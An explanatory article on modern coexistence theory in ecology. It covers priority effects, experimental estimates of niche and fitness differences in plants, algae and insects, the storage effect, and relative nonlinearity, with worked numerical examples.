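Priority effects cannot arise from diets alone in MacArthur's model as Chesson presents it, because the overlap formula never gives more than 1. Sakarchi and Germain suggest these effects arise when each species wastes what the other needs. Wild pigs digging for food may destroy groundhog habitat, and groundhogs digging tunnels may destroy the pigs' food. Whichever species is more common does more damage to the other. Sakarchi and Germain expect such pairs to be uncommon, though less so among microbes, which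 release waste products into their surroundings.

In *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019) grew four strains of yeast that live in flower nectar and tested whether each could invade the others. They used artificial nectar with two levels of sugar and three of acidity. In 13 of the 32 combinations of strains and nectar that they analysed, neither strain could invade the other, which is a priority effect. In the other 19, one strain excluded the other, so no pair coexisted. Only 6 of the 13 priority effects and 8 of the 19 exclusions were statistically clear, so many of the individual results are uncertain.

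More sugar made the strains more equal in fitness, but each was still at a disadvantage when rare, so the result was more priority effects rather than coexistence. A weaker strain never invaded a stronger one, though under some conditions it could resist invasion if it was there first. Most of these priority effects persisted when Grainger and colleagues added large amounts of amino acids, a key nutrient, so the first strain was probably not just using up the food. They suspect toxins or subtler changes in the mix of nutrients.

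Nectar yeasts may be unusual, but ecologists have also tended to overlook priority effects. Grainger and colleagues found that in earlier tests of the theory, researchers had reported overlap above 1 for an average of 17 percent of species interactions. Those researchers were looking for coexistence or a consistent winner, and they usually left such pairs out of their later analyses.

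## Measuring niche and fitness differences in experiments

The competition coefficients in the examples so far were made up, but ecologists estimate them for real species by measuring how well individuals do among different numbers of neighbours. Annual plants suit this work because each one germinates, sets seed and dies within a year, so an ecologist can measure its lifetime success by counting its seeds.

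### Growing plants among different neighbours

To compare two plant species, an ecologist grows individuals of each alone, among their own species and among the other species, with neighbours at several densities. The plants grown alone show how many seeds each species makes without competition. The drop in seed number as neighbours increase shows how strongly each species competes.

In *Phylogenetic relatedness and the determinants of competitive outcomes*, Godoy, Kraft and Levine (2014) measured niche and fitness differences among 18 annual plant species on a nature reserve in California. They cleared and fenced 500 square metres and laid out 176 plots. In each plot they sowed one background species at 2, 4, 8 or 16 grams of seed per square metre, then planted single individuals of all the species among it. They also grew every species in plots without neighbours. In early spring they counted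 the competitors within 7 centimetres of each study plant, and later they weighed its seeds to work out how many it had made. They separately measured what share of the seeds germinated and what share of buried seeds survived.

Some seeds lie in the soil for more than a year before they germinate, so the model that Godoy and colleagues fitted counts seeds instead of plants. From one year to the next, the number of W seeds in the soil multiplies by

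(1 − g_W)s_W + g_W F_W

where g is the share of seeds that germinate, s is the share of the remaining seeds that survive the year, and F is the number of seeds that each germinated plant makes. Crowding reduces F:

F_W = λ_W / (1 + α_WW n_W + α_WS n_S)

Here λ is the number of seeds a plant makes without neighbours, and n_W and n_S are the numbers of germinated plants of each species. The equations for S are the same with the subscripts swapped. In this model the first few neighbours do the most harm, whereas in the Lotka–Volterra equations every extra competitor reduces growth by the same amount. If α is 0.1, ten neighbours cut a plant's seeds to half of λ, and another ten cut them only to a third of λ.

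### From seed counts to overlap and fitness

Ecologists calculate niche overlap from the four coefficients as before, but the fitness ratio needs an extra term, which Godoy and Levine derived by following Chesson's method:

κS/κW = (η_S − 1)/(η_W − 1) × √(α_WW·α_WS / (α_SS·α_SW))

η = λg / (1 − (1 − g)s)

η (eta) is a species' net seed yield without competition, meaning the number of seeds it makes for each seed that leaves the soil by germinating or dying. A species with a yield of 1 only just replaces itself, so η − 1 measures how much crowding it can take before it starts to decline. In the Lotka–Volterra example, each coefficient was a fraction of the species' maximum growth rate, which already allowed for differences in fertility. The coefficients here describe only sensitivity to neighbours, so fertility has to come in separately.

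Suppose half the seeds of S and W germinate each year and half of the rest survive. Without neighbours, a W plant makes 16.5 seeds on average and an S plant makes 61.5, which gives net yields of 11 and 41. Each plant harms its own species by 1 and the other species by 0.2. Overlap is then 0.2, the square root in the fitness formula is 1, and the fitness ratio is (41 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 4. W persists because this ratio is below the limit of 1/0.2, or 5.

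The invasion test leads to the same conclusion. On its own, S levels off at 40 plants in each patch of ground, because the crowding term is then 1 + 40 = 41, which cancels its net yield. A scarce W plant among them makes a ninth of its maximum number of seeds, since 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 9. With the seeds that survive in the soil, this is enough for W to grow by about 17 percent a year. If the overlap is 0.3 instead, the limit on the fitness ratio falls to 3.3. W plants then make only a thirteenth of their maximum, and W shrinks by about 12 percent a year until it dies out.

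Godoy and colleagues applied these formulas to all 153 pairs of their 18 species and predicted that only 12 would coexist. In most pairs, the fitness difference was too large for the niche difference to offset. Niche differences averaged about 0.3, enough to offset a fitness ratio of roughly 1.5, but the average fitness ratio was 5 even among pairs whose ancestors separated 100 million years ago, and 25 among those that separated 250 million years ago. The weakest competitors were up to three times as sensitive to crowding as the strongest and sometimes had a thousandth of the strongest competitors' net seed yield.

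Yet all 18 species live on the reserve. Godoy and colleagues suggest that some species that lost in their plots may win on drier, rockier soils elsewhere. The experiment also covered only one growing season, with some extra water from sprinklers, so it could not detect any protection that comes from differences between years. In 15 percent of pairs, plants harmed the other species more than their own. Godoy and colleagues set the overlap of these pairs to 1, so their analysis of niche differences leaves out possible priority effects.

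### Letting one species invade another

Organisms that reproduce quickly allow a more direct approach. Narwani, Alexandrou and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence that evolutionary relatedness does not affect the ecological mechanisms*, grew eight species of freshwater green algae in small wells and replaced a tenth of the liquid every day. By day 36 each population had stopped growing. The researchers then added a small number of cells of a second species, the invader, to each well and measured how fast the invader grew over six days. Testing seven invaders against each resident, with three repeats, took 168 wells.

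From these growth rates they calculated each species' sensitivity to competition:

sensitivity = (growth rate alone − growth rate as invader) / growth rate alone

In the original Lotka–Volterra example, W grows at r_W when alone and at 0.2 r_W when it invades S, so its sensitivity is 0.8. The sensitivity of S is 0.2. Niche overlap is the square root of the product of the two sensitivities, and the fitness ratio is the square root of the larger divided by the smaller. This gives a niche overlap of 0.4 and a fitness ratio of 2, the same values as before, without estimates of the four competition coefficients.

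Narwani and colleagues analysed 25 of the 28 possible pairs. They dropped one because the two species looked alike under the microscope, and two because one alga grew faster beside its competitor than alone, which the formulas do not allow for. The species coexisted in 11 of the 25 pairs. One species excluded the other in 12, and neither could invade the other in the remaining two.

Pairs of algae with larger niche differences were more likely to coexist, while the fitness ratio alone explained very little. Among the Californian plants, large fitness differences were the main obstacle to coexistence. The algae were probably much more evenly matched, since even the most unequal pair had a fitness ratio slightly below 2. The two studies calculated the ratio differently, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference between them.

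A well of nutrient solution is very different from a lake, so Narwani and colleagues compared their results with a government survey of more than 1,100 American lakes. Species pairs that had coexisted in the laboratory occurred together in more lakes than pairs that had not, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

### Choosing a design

Narwani and colleagues favour the invasion design because it needs less data than fitting a model and does not depend on choosing the right equations for competition. This seems a good argument for fast-growing organisms, since the experiment directly measures the growth rate that the theory is about. But the resident has to reach a steady population first, which took the algae five weeks and would take many trees centuries. The design also does not show why one species wins, and Narwani and colleagues recommend fitting a model to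 answer that question.

The density experiment with plants takes a single season, and the ecologist can tell from the fitted model whether a species loses because it makes few seeds or because it suffers more from crowding. But the ecologist has to calculate how a rare species would grow among an established competitor, a situation that may never have occurred in the plots. The answer depends on the curve that relates crowding to seed number. Godoy and colleagues also assumed that the effects of several competing species add up, which is difficult to check.

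For long-lived species, ecologists often have to rely on field censuses, in which they record the same individuals or plots year after year. These records include the effects of droughts, pests and other conditions that experiments leave out. But ecologists don't control the densities in a census, so it is hard to separate the effects of competitors from those of the site. Even decades of records can be too short for a forest, because canopy trees rarely die.

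Microbes and tiny animals are useful in these experiments because they produce many generations in a few weeks. In *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, short invasion experiments with laboratory bacteria showed that invaders established better when their niches differed more from those of the residents. In *Linking Individual Performance to Density‐Dependent Population Dynamics to Understand Temperature‐Mediated Genotype Coexistence*, Bruijning, De Meester and colleagues (2025) followed populations of water fleas in 114 aquaria for 28 days. The water fleas were all of one species, some from Norway and some from Belgium. Twice a week the team isolated two individuals from each aquarium in permeable tubes, which kept them exposed to the crowding around them, and measured their survival, growth and reproduction.

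Bruijning and colleagues used these records to build a model of the whole population and calculate overlap and competitive ability. Warmer water made the southern water fleas more likely to exclude the northern ones, partly because the two groups produced different proportions of female offspring. Measuring only population growth would not have revealed this cause. However, this approach requires a much more complicated model, with separate equations for seven aspects of an individual's life.

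### Do relatives or similar species compete more?

Charles Darwin argued that closely related species compete more severely because they have similar needs. Many ecologists have relied on this idea to infer competition from family trees. They conclude that competition has removed close relatives from a meadow if its species are less closely related than a random selection would be. But relatives may also be similar in competitive ability, which would make it easier for them to coexist.

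Godoy and colleagues found no connection between relatedness and niche differences. Distant relatives tended to have larger fitness differences, but the correlation was weak (0.17) and many distant relatives had similar fitness. The strongest competitors clustered around the daisy family, and the two weakest were members of the geranium family. The 12 pairs predicted to coexist were no more closely related than pairs picked at random. The most closely related pairs had separated about 50 million years ago, so the results provide little evidence about species that split recently.

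Among the algae, relatedness did not predict coexistence, niche differences or fitness differences. It also did not predict which of 325 pairs of genera occurred together in the lakes. Adler and colleagues conclude from 13 studies of evolution and relatedness that relatedness is often linked more closely to fitness differences than to niche differences. They cite the algae as one example, although the link with fitness there was at most a hint. Still, both experiments give ecologists good reason to stop treating relatedness as a measure of niche overlap.

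Traits such as height or the timing of growth are no simpler to interpret. In *Plant functional traits and the multidimensional nature of species coexistence*, Kraft, Godoy and Levine (2015) compared the traits of annual plants with their niche and fitness differences. Single traits were often correlated with fitness differences, but only combinations of traits could describe niche differences. Several traits were associated with both kinds of difference.

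Annual plants that grow at different times of year compete less, which lowers their niche overlap. But in field experiments with native and exotic annuals, the later species also tended to be the stronger competitor, and this advantage could outweigh the lower overlap. A difference in timing is therefore not enough to show that two species can coexist.

### What ecologists have measured so far

To find out how researchers had used the theory, Adler and colleagues searched more than 7,000 publications that cited Chesson's 2000 paper. They found 1,230 candidates and kept the 84 studies of at least two interacting populations in a particular place and time.

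Of these, 61 measured niche and fitness differences, while 24 tried to estimate how much particular mechanisms, such as the storage effect, contribute to invasion growth rates. A few did both. Measuring niche and fitness differences is easier, because it requires only a simple model and a short experiment, but it gives less information about causes. A niche overlap of 0.2, for example, could come from different diets, different diseases or something else. For this reason, 49 of the 61 studies also looked at what might alter these differences, most often environmental conditions. Nine examined water supply, and their results varied widely, even between pairs of species within the same study.

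The evidence comes from a narrow range of places and organisms. Nearly half the studies (41) dealt with grasslands or similar plant communities, and 33 of those included annual plants, mainly in California, Spain and Australia. Results from annuals may not hold for trees or large animals, which live for decades and compete differently as they grow.

### Errors in estimating competition

Even a well-chosen model gives the wrong answer if the competition coefficients are wrong. Adler and colleagues warn of several statistical errors, which are usually worse in field censuses than in experiments.

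One error in measuring competition arises when researchers leave out something that affects both the plants they study and the competitors around them. Suppose some patches of a meadow are more fertile than others, and nobody measures the soil. Plants on fertile soil have more neighbours but also make more seeds, so crowding seems to do little harm. Sometimes competitors even appear to help each other.

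Mistakes in counting competitors can also distort the results. If an ecologist misses half the plants of a species one year and counts them all the next, the species seems to have doubled from a low density, although its numbers have not changed. An overcount has the opposite effect. After many such mistakes, the species appears to limit itself more strongly than it does, and the effects of other species can look too weak.

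Immigration causes similar trouble in small plots. If seeds blow in, a plot with only two adults of a species may contain dozens of seedlings. An ecologist who credits them all to those two adults will overestimate how well the species does when it is rare, and therefore how strongly it limits itself.

Counting errors and overlooked immigration both tend to make coexistence look easier than it is. In the worked example with an overlap of 0.3, W dies out. But if an ecologist overestimated each species' effect on itself by 20 percent and underestimated its effect on the other by 20 percent, the calculated overlap would be 0.2 and W would appear to persist.

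The best protection against counting errors is an experiment in which researchers set the densities themselves. Where that is impossible, they can estimate the size of these errors and allow for them in the model.

Even without such biases, limited data may not settle whether two species can coexist. *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors* describes a laboratory experiment with two species of water flea. At constant temperature, the central estimate was that both would persist, with one about eight times as abundant as the other, but some of the values that fitted the data would have ruled out coexistence.

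### Checking the predictions

A model that fits past data well may still fail to predict what happens when a species becomes rare. Researchers can check for this by testing its predictions on new data, but few do. Of the 64 studies in the review that fitted their own models, 49 reported no check, 9 compared the model with the data used to build it, and only 6 used independent data. Adler and colleagues include many of their own papers in this criticism. In 2010, for instance, Adler and two colleagues trusted a model of perennial plants because it reproduced patterns in the census data used to build it.

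Ecologists now recommend harder tests of their models. If they have fitted a model to census data, they could remove one species from some plots and see whether the others respond as predicted. With short-lived organisms, they can let the species compete until the outcome is clear. Hart and colleagues did this in 2019 and found good agreement with predictions from short experiments.

Terry (2024), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, ran a test of this kind with two fruit fly species from the Australian rainforest, one from the cool highlands and the other from the warmer lowlands. Terry started 240 small populations of the highland fly in vials at 24 °C and raised the temperature by 0.4 °C each generation. At intervals, Terry added small groups of the lowland fly to half the populations. The temperature fluctuated as it rose for half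 the populations with lowland flies and half of those without. Terry counted every fly for ten generations and used the counts to fit models of growth and competition.

When the temperature rose steadily, the theory predicted that the highland fly would lose its ability to persist beside its competitor in about generation 8, but on average it disappeared in generation 6. With fluctuating temperatures, the predicted generation was 6.6 and the observed one was 5.8. Extinction can be expected to come somewhat earlier than predicted, because the theory identifies the temperature at which a rare species can no longer recover. A vial held only about 20 females on average, so a population could easily die out by chance before that point, and no flies could arrive from elsewhere to restart it.

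Terry used the same flies to fit the models and to test them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When he refitted the highland fly's model without the populations in the main test, the predicted temperature of exclusion rose from about 26.7 to 27.4 °C. He considers the two predictions comparable, given the wide uncertainty, but the vials did not reach 27.4 °C until generation 10. The predictions also depended on how the model represented random variation between vials. Under a simpler assumption, the model predicted a range of temperatures with priority effects instead of one with coexistence.

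Terry also simulated the populations directly, without using coexistence theory, and these forecasts came closer to the actual time of extinction. However, under a steady rise in temperature, the simulations predicted almost the same extinction time with competitors (6.29 generations) as without them (6.31), whereas the real flies lasted 6.1 generations with competitors and 7.6 alone. Coexistence theory predicted the date less accurately but was better at showing that competition mattered. Terry thinks even this accuracy is close to the best that ecologists can expect, since he had complete counts, a controlled climate and far more repeats than most studies have.

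## Fluctuating conditions and the storage effect

The California experiment lasted one season, so it could not capture differences between years, which may protect some of its 18 plants. The most studied mechanism of this kind is the storage effect.

The storage effect requires three things. First, the species must respond differently to conditions, so that a good year for S is not always a good year for W. Second, when a species is common, it must face stronger competition in its good years. If S covers a meadow, a year that suits S brings up its seedlings everywhere, and they crowd each other. When W is scarce, its seedlings are too few to crowd each other, so they find plenty of room in a year that suits W but not S. Third, some life stage must survive bad years with little loss, as buried seeds and adult trees do. Otherwise one bad year could cancel the gains of several good ones.

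### A worked example: the lottery model

Chesson and Warner worked out the storage effect with the lottery model, which Ellner and colleagues later used for their simulated forest. In the original version, each site is a territory on a coral reef that holds one adult fish. Every year a fraction d of the adults of both species dies, and each species wins empty territories in proportion to the young it produces.

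When W is scarce, S produces nearly all the young and wins nearly all the empty territories, which comes to about d new territories for each S adult. If a W adult produces R times as many young as an S adult, it wins d × R territories on average. In one year, W's numbers therefore multiply by

1 − d + dR

Let a tenth of the adults die each year. In one year out of four, W breeds five times better than S (R = 5), and in the other three it breeds five times worse (R = 0.2). W then multiplies by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 in a good year and by 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 in a bad one. The invasion growth rate is the average of the logarithms:

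W's invasion growth rate = 0.25 × ln 1.4 + 0.75 × ln 0.92 = +0.022

S's invasion growth rate = 0.75 × ln 1.4 + 0.25 × ln 0.92 = +0.23

Both rates are positive, so both species persist, even though S is the better breeder in three years out of four. W recovers slowly, taking about 32 years to double.

W can recover because it can grow by 40 percent in a good year but can never shrink by more than 10 percent, its adult death rate, in a bad one. Even if W produced no young in its bad years, its invasion growth rate would be 0.005, slightly above zero. Chesson showed in *The stabilizing effect of a random environment* (1982) that a species in this model can persist if conditions favour it enough during its good periods, however strongly they favour the other species the rest of the time.

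If all the adults die each year, none survive from good years into bad ones. W's numbers then multiply by 5 or by 0.2, and its invasion growth rate is 0.25 × ln 5 + 0.75 × ln 0.2, or −0.80. With the same breeding, W persists only if fewer than about 27 percent of adults die each year. Very long lives don't help W much, because few territories fall vacant in its good years. If only 2 percent of adults died each year, its invasion growth rate would be 0.007.

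W also needs the good years. If it bred only a fifth as well as S every year, its population would shrink by 8 percent annually. A lower death rate would slow this decline but could not reverse it, because W would always lose more territories than it won.

### Covariance between environment and competition

The lottery model is only one case. In 1994 Chesson published a way to measure the storage effect in many different models, by splitting a species' growth rate into parts. Let E be the growth that a species gains from favourable conditions in a particular year, and C the growth that it loses to competition. Both are measured from a baseline at which the population holds steady. For small fluctuations,

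r ≈ E − C + γEC

The last term allows the harm from competition to depend on conditions. If γ (gamma) is zero, a given level of competition reduces growth by the same amount every year. If γ is negative, the same competition reduces growth less in bad years than in good ones, which ecologists call buffered growth. In the lottery model, γ equals −(1 − d)/d, which is −9 when a tenth of the adults die each year and zero when they all do.

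Over many years, the average of the last term is approximately γ times the covariance between E and C. This covariance is positive if competition tends to be strong in a species' good years and negative if it tends to be weak in them. The storage effect is the advantage that a scarce species gets from this term compared with a common one. For two species with the same death rate, when W is scarce and S is common,

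storage effect for W = γ × cov(E_W, C_W) − γ × cov(E_S, C_S)

Suppose the fivefold differences in breeding come equally from both species. In W's good years, W's breeding rises by a factor of 2.24 (the square root of 5) and S's falls by the same factor. In S's good years, the reverse happens. Since S produces nearly all the young, competition for territories is strong when S breeds well and weak when it breeds badly. The covariance is therefore positive for S, at 0.0049, and negative for W, at −0.0049. Multiplying by −9 gives a loss of 0.044 a year for S and a gain of 0.044 for W, so the storage effect is about 0.087.

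The exact calculation gives a similar answer. If both species bred at their average rate every year (averaged on a log scale), W would shrink at a rate of 0.057. With fluctuations it grows at 0.022, so fluctuations add 0.079 to its growth rate. The formula gives a slightly higher figure because it assumes fluctuations smaller than the fivefold difference here.

The storage effect can also be negative. If W did well in the same years as S but responded more strongly, it would face intense competition in its best years, and the covariance term would reduce its growth rate when it was scarce. Chesson's full partition has other terms, including one for relative nonlinearity, which arises when species' responses to a fluctuating limiting factor differ in curvature.

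The word "storage" is somewhat misleading, according to *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*. The lottery model and the standard model of annual plants both need a long-lived stage to make γ differ from zero, but later models have produced a storage effect without one. All of these models require the harm done by competition to depend on conditions. According to the same paper, the number of species the effect can support is at most the number of limiting factors multiplied by the number of distinct environmental states. The reef has one limiting factor (vacant territories) and two kinds of year, so its limit is two species.

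### Why fluctuation alone is not enough

Barabás and colleagues consider it one of the theory's main achievements to have refuted an idea many ecologists once held, that storms, fires and other disturbances preserve diversity simply by killing part of the community and so reducing competition.

Their model of a single shared resource, with death rates of 0.2 for the first species and 0.3 for its rival, shows the mistake. If a disturbance leaves 10 units of the resource, the two species grow at 0.8 and 0.7 a year. If a shortage leaves only 1 unit, they shrink at 0.1 and 0.2. The rival's growth rate is 0.1 a year lower in both cases, and at any other level of the resource, so fluctuations neither prevent nor delay its exclusion.

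A disturbance can help species coexist if it affects them differently, for example by opening ground in years when one of them seeds heavily. But if weather raises and lowers the breeding of both reef species by the same factor, R doesn't change, and W does as well as it would in a constant climate.

Fluctuation can also endanger a species. Adler (2008), in *Environmental Variation, Stochastic Extinction, and Competitive Coexistence*, points out that single-species models in conservation biology predict a higher risk of extinction in a more variable environment, whereas coexistence theory predicts that variability can protect a weaker competitor. Both predictions can hold for the same species, as in the simulated forest of Ellner and colleagues.

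### Prairie grasses and desert annuals

Field tests of the storage effect began in the 1990s. Ecologists studied desert annuals, whose seeds can lie dormant in the soil, and in 1997 Carla Cáceres published a test on water fleas. In *Climate variability has a stabilizing effect on the coexistence of prairie grasses*, Adler, HilleRisLambers and colleagues (2006) noted that field studies had typically found a long-lived stage and species that responded differently to the environment. These findings showed that the storage effect was possible, but to show that it was operating, ecologists also needed evidence that competition was more severe in good years.

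Adler's team found this evidence in maps drawn by botanists at Hays, Kansas, who recorded every plant in a set of one-metre squares each year from the 1930s until 1972. The team analysed about three decades of the maps, a period that included two severe droughts, and focused on three perennial grasses that made up more than 95 percent of the plant cover. They divided the maps into cells two centimetres wide and fitted a model of how neighbours affected each species' chance of keeping a cell or spreading into a new one.

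All three ingredients were present. Most plants died within three years, but the oldest of each species reached 20, 21 and 34 years. The species' good years coincided only loosely, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.44. Warmer years, for example, favoured sideoats grama but not the other two grasses. Crowding reduced each species' growth most in good years, while in bad years neighbours had little effect or helped.

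Adler and colleagues then used the model to compare how fast each grass population grows when rare under the observed climate and under constant average conditions. Variation doubled the growth rate of sideoats grama, which could have persisted without it. The other two, hairy grama and little bluestem, declined under constant conditions and grew under variable ones, so by this estimate they need the variation to persist.

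This is strong evidence that the ingredients exist in a real prairie, but the growth rates are less certain, because nobody made a grass rare and measured its recovery or could observe Kansas under a constant climate. The comparison also includes all the effects of variation on growth, including any relative nonlinearity, and not just the storage effect. The result doesn't mean that a more variable climate would protect the grasses better. The team warned that more extreme years, or longer runs of one kind of year, could take the prairie outside the range of their data.

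Desert annuals allow a more direct calculation, because ecologists can follow them from germination to seed. *Functional tradeoffs determine species coexistence via the storage effect* (Angert, Huxman and colleagues, 2009) uses records from 72 permanent plots near Tucson, Arizona. From 1982 to 2007, researchers visited the plots after each rainfall to count how many winter annuals germinated, survived and set seed.

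The storage effect added 0.103 a year to the average species' growth rate when rare. About half of this (0.052) came from differences in which years the species germinated. Another 0.025 came from differences in which years their plants reproduced well, and the remaining 0.027 came from a link between the two. (The parts sum to 0.104 because of rounding.) A growth rate of 0.103 a year would double a scarce population in about seven years. But this is an average across species, and a weak competitor could still decline if its disadvantage exceeded the boost it received.

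Angert and colleagues also explained why the species had different good years. Some species grow fast and can spread a large area of leaves after heavy rain. Others grow slowly but use water efficiently, and their leaves work well in the cool spells after light rain. No species was good at both. The more two species differed in these traits, the more their reproductive success differed from year to year, mainly because they responded differently to rainfall. Few studies of coexistence have traced a protective mechanism back to the plants' physiology.

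In the Chihuahuan Desert, differences in germination alone raised each species' invasion growth rate by about 0.06 a year, according to Barabás and colleagues, close to the 0.052 from germination in the Tucson plots.

### Forests from the equator to Alaska

A tree can live for centuries while its seed crop varies greatly from year to year, so forests are a good place to look for a storage effect. In *Temporal coexistence mechanisms contribute to the latitudinal gradient in forest diversity*, Usinowicz, Chang-Yang and colleagues (2017) asked whether the effect is stronger in the tropics, which have far more tree species than colder regions. They compiled counts of seeds and seedlings from ten forests, ranging from Yasuní, almost on the equator in Ecuador, to Bonanza Creek in Alaska.

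They used the seedling counts in a model of forest dynamics to estimate how much competition between species remains, relative to competition within species, when species have their good seedling years at different times. Coexistence is easier when this percentage is lower. The typical value was below 40 percent in most of the tropical and subtropical forests. It was 42 and 45 percent in two subtropical forests in Taiwan, 45 to 48 percent in the three temperate forests, and 52 percent in Alaska. On average, it fell by 0.25 percentage points for each degree of latitude closer to the equator.

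Usinowicz and colleagues explain this trend by the length of the growing season. In Alaska, all the trees have to reproduce within the same few warm months. In the tropics, species can reproduce at different times of year, so a drought in February may ruin one species' crop and miss another's. The records fit this explanation, since pairs of species that seeded at different times of year also tended to have different good years. The forest at Pasoh in Malaysia fits less well, because hundreds of its species flower together at irregular intervals. Differences in timing do little to separate these species, so something else must help them coexist.

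The estimated size of the storage effect in each forest depends on the assumption that seedlings of different species compete strongly in their first year, and the evidence for this is mixed. When Barabás and colleagues removed the assumption in preliminary simulations, the effect was only about half as strong. The difference between tropical and northern forests is more reliable than the size of the effect in any one forest, although it is based on ten sites and on species compared two at a time.

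### How often the storage effect helps

The 2026 review by Adler and colleagues included 24 studies of particular mechanisms, 20 of which examined the storage effect over time. Only three examined its spatial counterpart, in which species do well in different places. Eight studies gave 94 usable estimates of the effect over time, mostly for individual species. The storage effect raised the invasion growth rate in an estimated 69 percent of cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 84 percent.

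If the storage effect had no real influence, sampling error would make about half the estimates positive and half negative. The confidence interval just includes 50 percent, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A less strict 90 percent interval, from 53 to 82 percent, excludes it. The reviewers call this solid evidence that the storage effect is more likely to stabilize communities than to destabilize them, at least where ecologists have looked for it. Their conclusion seems slightly too confident for eight studies.

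The larger effects are more persuasive. In 11 cases the storage effect was strong enough to decide whether a species could recover from rarity, and in nine of these it helped the species recover. But most of the estimates came from models that nobody had tested on independent data, and only 8 of the 22 mechanism studies checked for this gave any measure of uncertainty.

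## Fluctuating resources and relative nonlinearity

In the single-resource model of Barabás and colleagues, disturbance could not save the weaker species because both species' growth rates rise linearly with the resource. Real growth curves usually bend. An animal needs time to catch and digest each item of food, so beyond a certain point extra food hardly helps it. If two species' curves bend by different amounts, fluctuations in a shared resource can change which one wins, or allow both to persist. Ecologists call this effect relative nonlinearity. Unlike the storage effect, it doesn't require the species to do well at different times.

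### Averaging a curved response

Suppose S grows at a rate of 2R/(R + 1) − 0.9 a year, where R is the amount of the resource, and W grows at 0.5(R − 1). As R increases, S's birth rate levels off below 2, while W's growth rate keeps rising linearly.

| Resource (R) | Growth rate of S | Growth rate of W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.57 | −0.40 |
| 0.82 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 1.475 | +0.29 | +0.24 |
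| 2.75 | +0.57 | +0.88 |

If the resource now spends half its time at 0.2 and half at 2.75, it averages 1.475. At a steady 1.475, S would grow at 0.29. With the fluctuations, S's losses when the resource is scarce cancel its gains when the resource is abundant, so its average growth rate is zero. W's average growth rate is still 0.24, the same as at a steady 1.475.

S loses out because of a mathematical rule called Jensen's inequality. When a curve bends downward, the average of the responses is lower than the response to the average. To see why, draw a straight line that touches S's curve at the average resource level. The curve lies below the line everywhere else, so any departure from the average, up or down, leaves S worse off than a straight-line species would be. For small fluctuations,

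average growth ≈ growth at the average R + ½ × curvature × variance of R

Curvature here means the second derivative of the growth rate, which is negative for S and zero for W. The formula is only rough for swings this large, and gives S an average growth rate of about 0.08 instead of zero.

### Two species on one resource

When the resource supply is constant, the R* rule applies and S wins, because S can persist on 0.82 units of the resource while W needs 1. S holds the resource at 0.82, and at that level a small W population shrinks at a rate of 0.09 a year.

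But S may not hold the resource steady. If the resource is a prey population, S and its prey can repeatedly boom and crash. When prey are plentiful, each S individual eats only a little more than before, so the prey keep multiplying until S becomes numerous enough to make them crash. Suppose this cycle takes the resource evenly between 0.2 and 2.75. S's average growth rate is then zero, as it must be for a resident. A scarce W grows at 0.24 a year, because the average resource level is now well above the 1 unit W needs.

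When W is the resident, its growth increases in proportion to any extra resource, which damps the cycle and holds the resource at 1. When S is rare, it then grows at 0.1 a year. Both species can therefore invade, even though they share a single resource and the weather never changes. The fluctuations raise W's invasion growth rate from −0.09 to +0.24 and leave S's unchanged.

Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, simulated a case like this with two predators that eat the same prey. The first can live on a steady prey density of 100, while the second needs about 110. But the first predator's growth rate can never exceed 0.05, while the second grows at about 0.09 when prey density is 200. Alone with the prey, the first predator settles into a cycle with an average prey density above 110. When Armstrong and McGehee added a trace of the second predator to this cycle, it increased,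 and all three populations went on cycling together. The result was the same when they started with the second predator and added a trace of the first.

Koch found this kind of coexistence in computer simulations in 1974, and McGehee and Armstrong proved in 1977 that it can last. The proof was necessary because, with three interacting populations, a species that can invade might still fall to lower and lower minimums, as in the rock-paper-scissors loops. McGehee and Armstrong ruled this out by identifying a range of densities, all safely above zero, that the populations can enter but never leave.

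Armstrong and McGehee concluded from these results that the competitive exclusion principle applies in general only to species coexisting at fixed densities. They cite a 1975 proof by Zicarelli that any number of species can coexist on one living resource. Such coexistence requires a resource that can fluctuate. In their models of a nonliving resource with a fixed total, such as space that becomes free as soon as its occupant dies, a single resource always settles to a steady level. The species that tolerates the lowest level then excludes the others, no matter how nonlinear the growth curves are.

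### When fluctuations help only one species

For relative nonlinearity to protect both species, each must change the fluctuations in a way that favours the other. When S is common, it must make the resource fluctuate, even though it does best when the resource is steady, and when W is common, it must reduce the fluctuations it benefits from. The ecologist Richard Levins called W's effect "consuming the variance". As in resource partitioning, each species uses up more of what it depends on than of what its competitor depends on.

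If the resource fluctuates whichever species is common, the fluctuations may change which species wins rather than let both persist. Suppose the weather makes the resource swing between 0.2 and 1.8 when W is the resident. The average is still 1, so W holds steady, but a scarce S now shrinks at 0.09 a year instead of growing at 0.1. If the resource also swings between 0.2 and 2.75 when S is the resident, W can invade S but S can't invade W, so W persists and S is eliminated.

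If the resource instead fluctuates only when W is common and stays at 0.82 when S is common, each species' population shrinks at about 0.09 a year when rare. Whichever species establishes itself first therefore keeps the other out, which is a priority effect on a single resource.

Relative nonlinearity can also speed up exclusion if fluctuations harm the weaker competitor. If the death rate of S rises from 0.9 to 1.1, S needs 1.22 units of the resource and becomes the weaker competitor. With W holding the resource at a steady 1, S shrinks at 0.1 a year and takes about seven years to halve. If the resource swings between 0.2 and 1.8, S shrinks at 0.29 a year and halves in less than two and a half years.

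Chesson argued in 2000 that relative nonlinearity has a limited ability to produce coexistence by itself and mainly modifies other mechanisms, for example by weakening a dominant competitor. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* disputes this as a general rule. It considers a "gleaner", which can live on a low, steady supply, and an "opportunist", which gains more from a glut, and shows that the outcome depends on what makes the resource vary:

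- In predator-prey cycles, coexistence is possible, because the gleaner consumes quickly when the resource is scarce and so tends to set off the cycles that help the opportunist.
- A varying rate of supply, such as seasonal runoff into a lake, can also allow coexistence. The opportunist's births respond more sharply to a surplus, so its population soon grows and eats the surplus away. The gleaner responds less and leaves more variation behind.
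- Random variation in the birth or death rates of the resource population does not produce coexistence. A scarcer resource tends to vary less in absolute terms, and the gleaner keeps the resource scarcer, so it also reduces the variation that its rival needs.

Chesson's view therefore seems right for the third case and too pessimistic for the other two. Even in those two, coexistence is possible but not guaranteed, because the gleaner must create enough variation to offset the opportunist's disadvantage when supply is steady.

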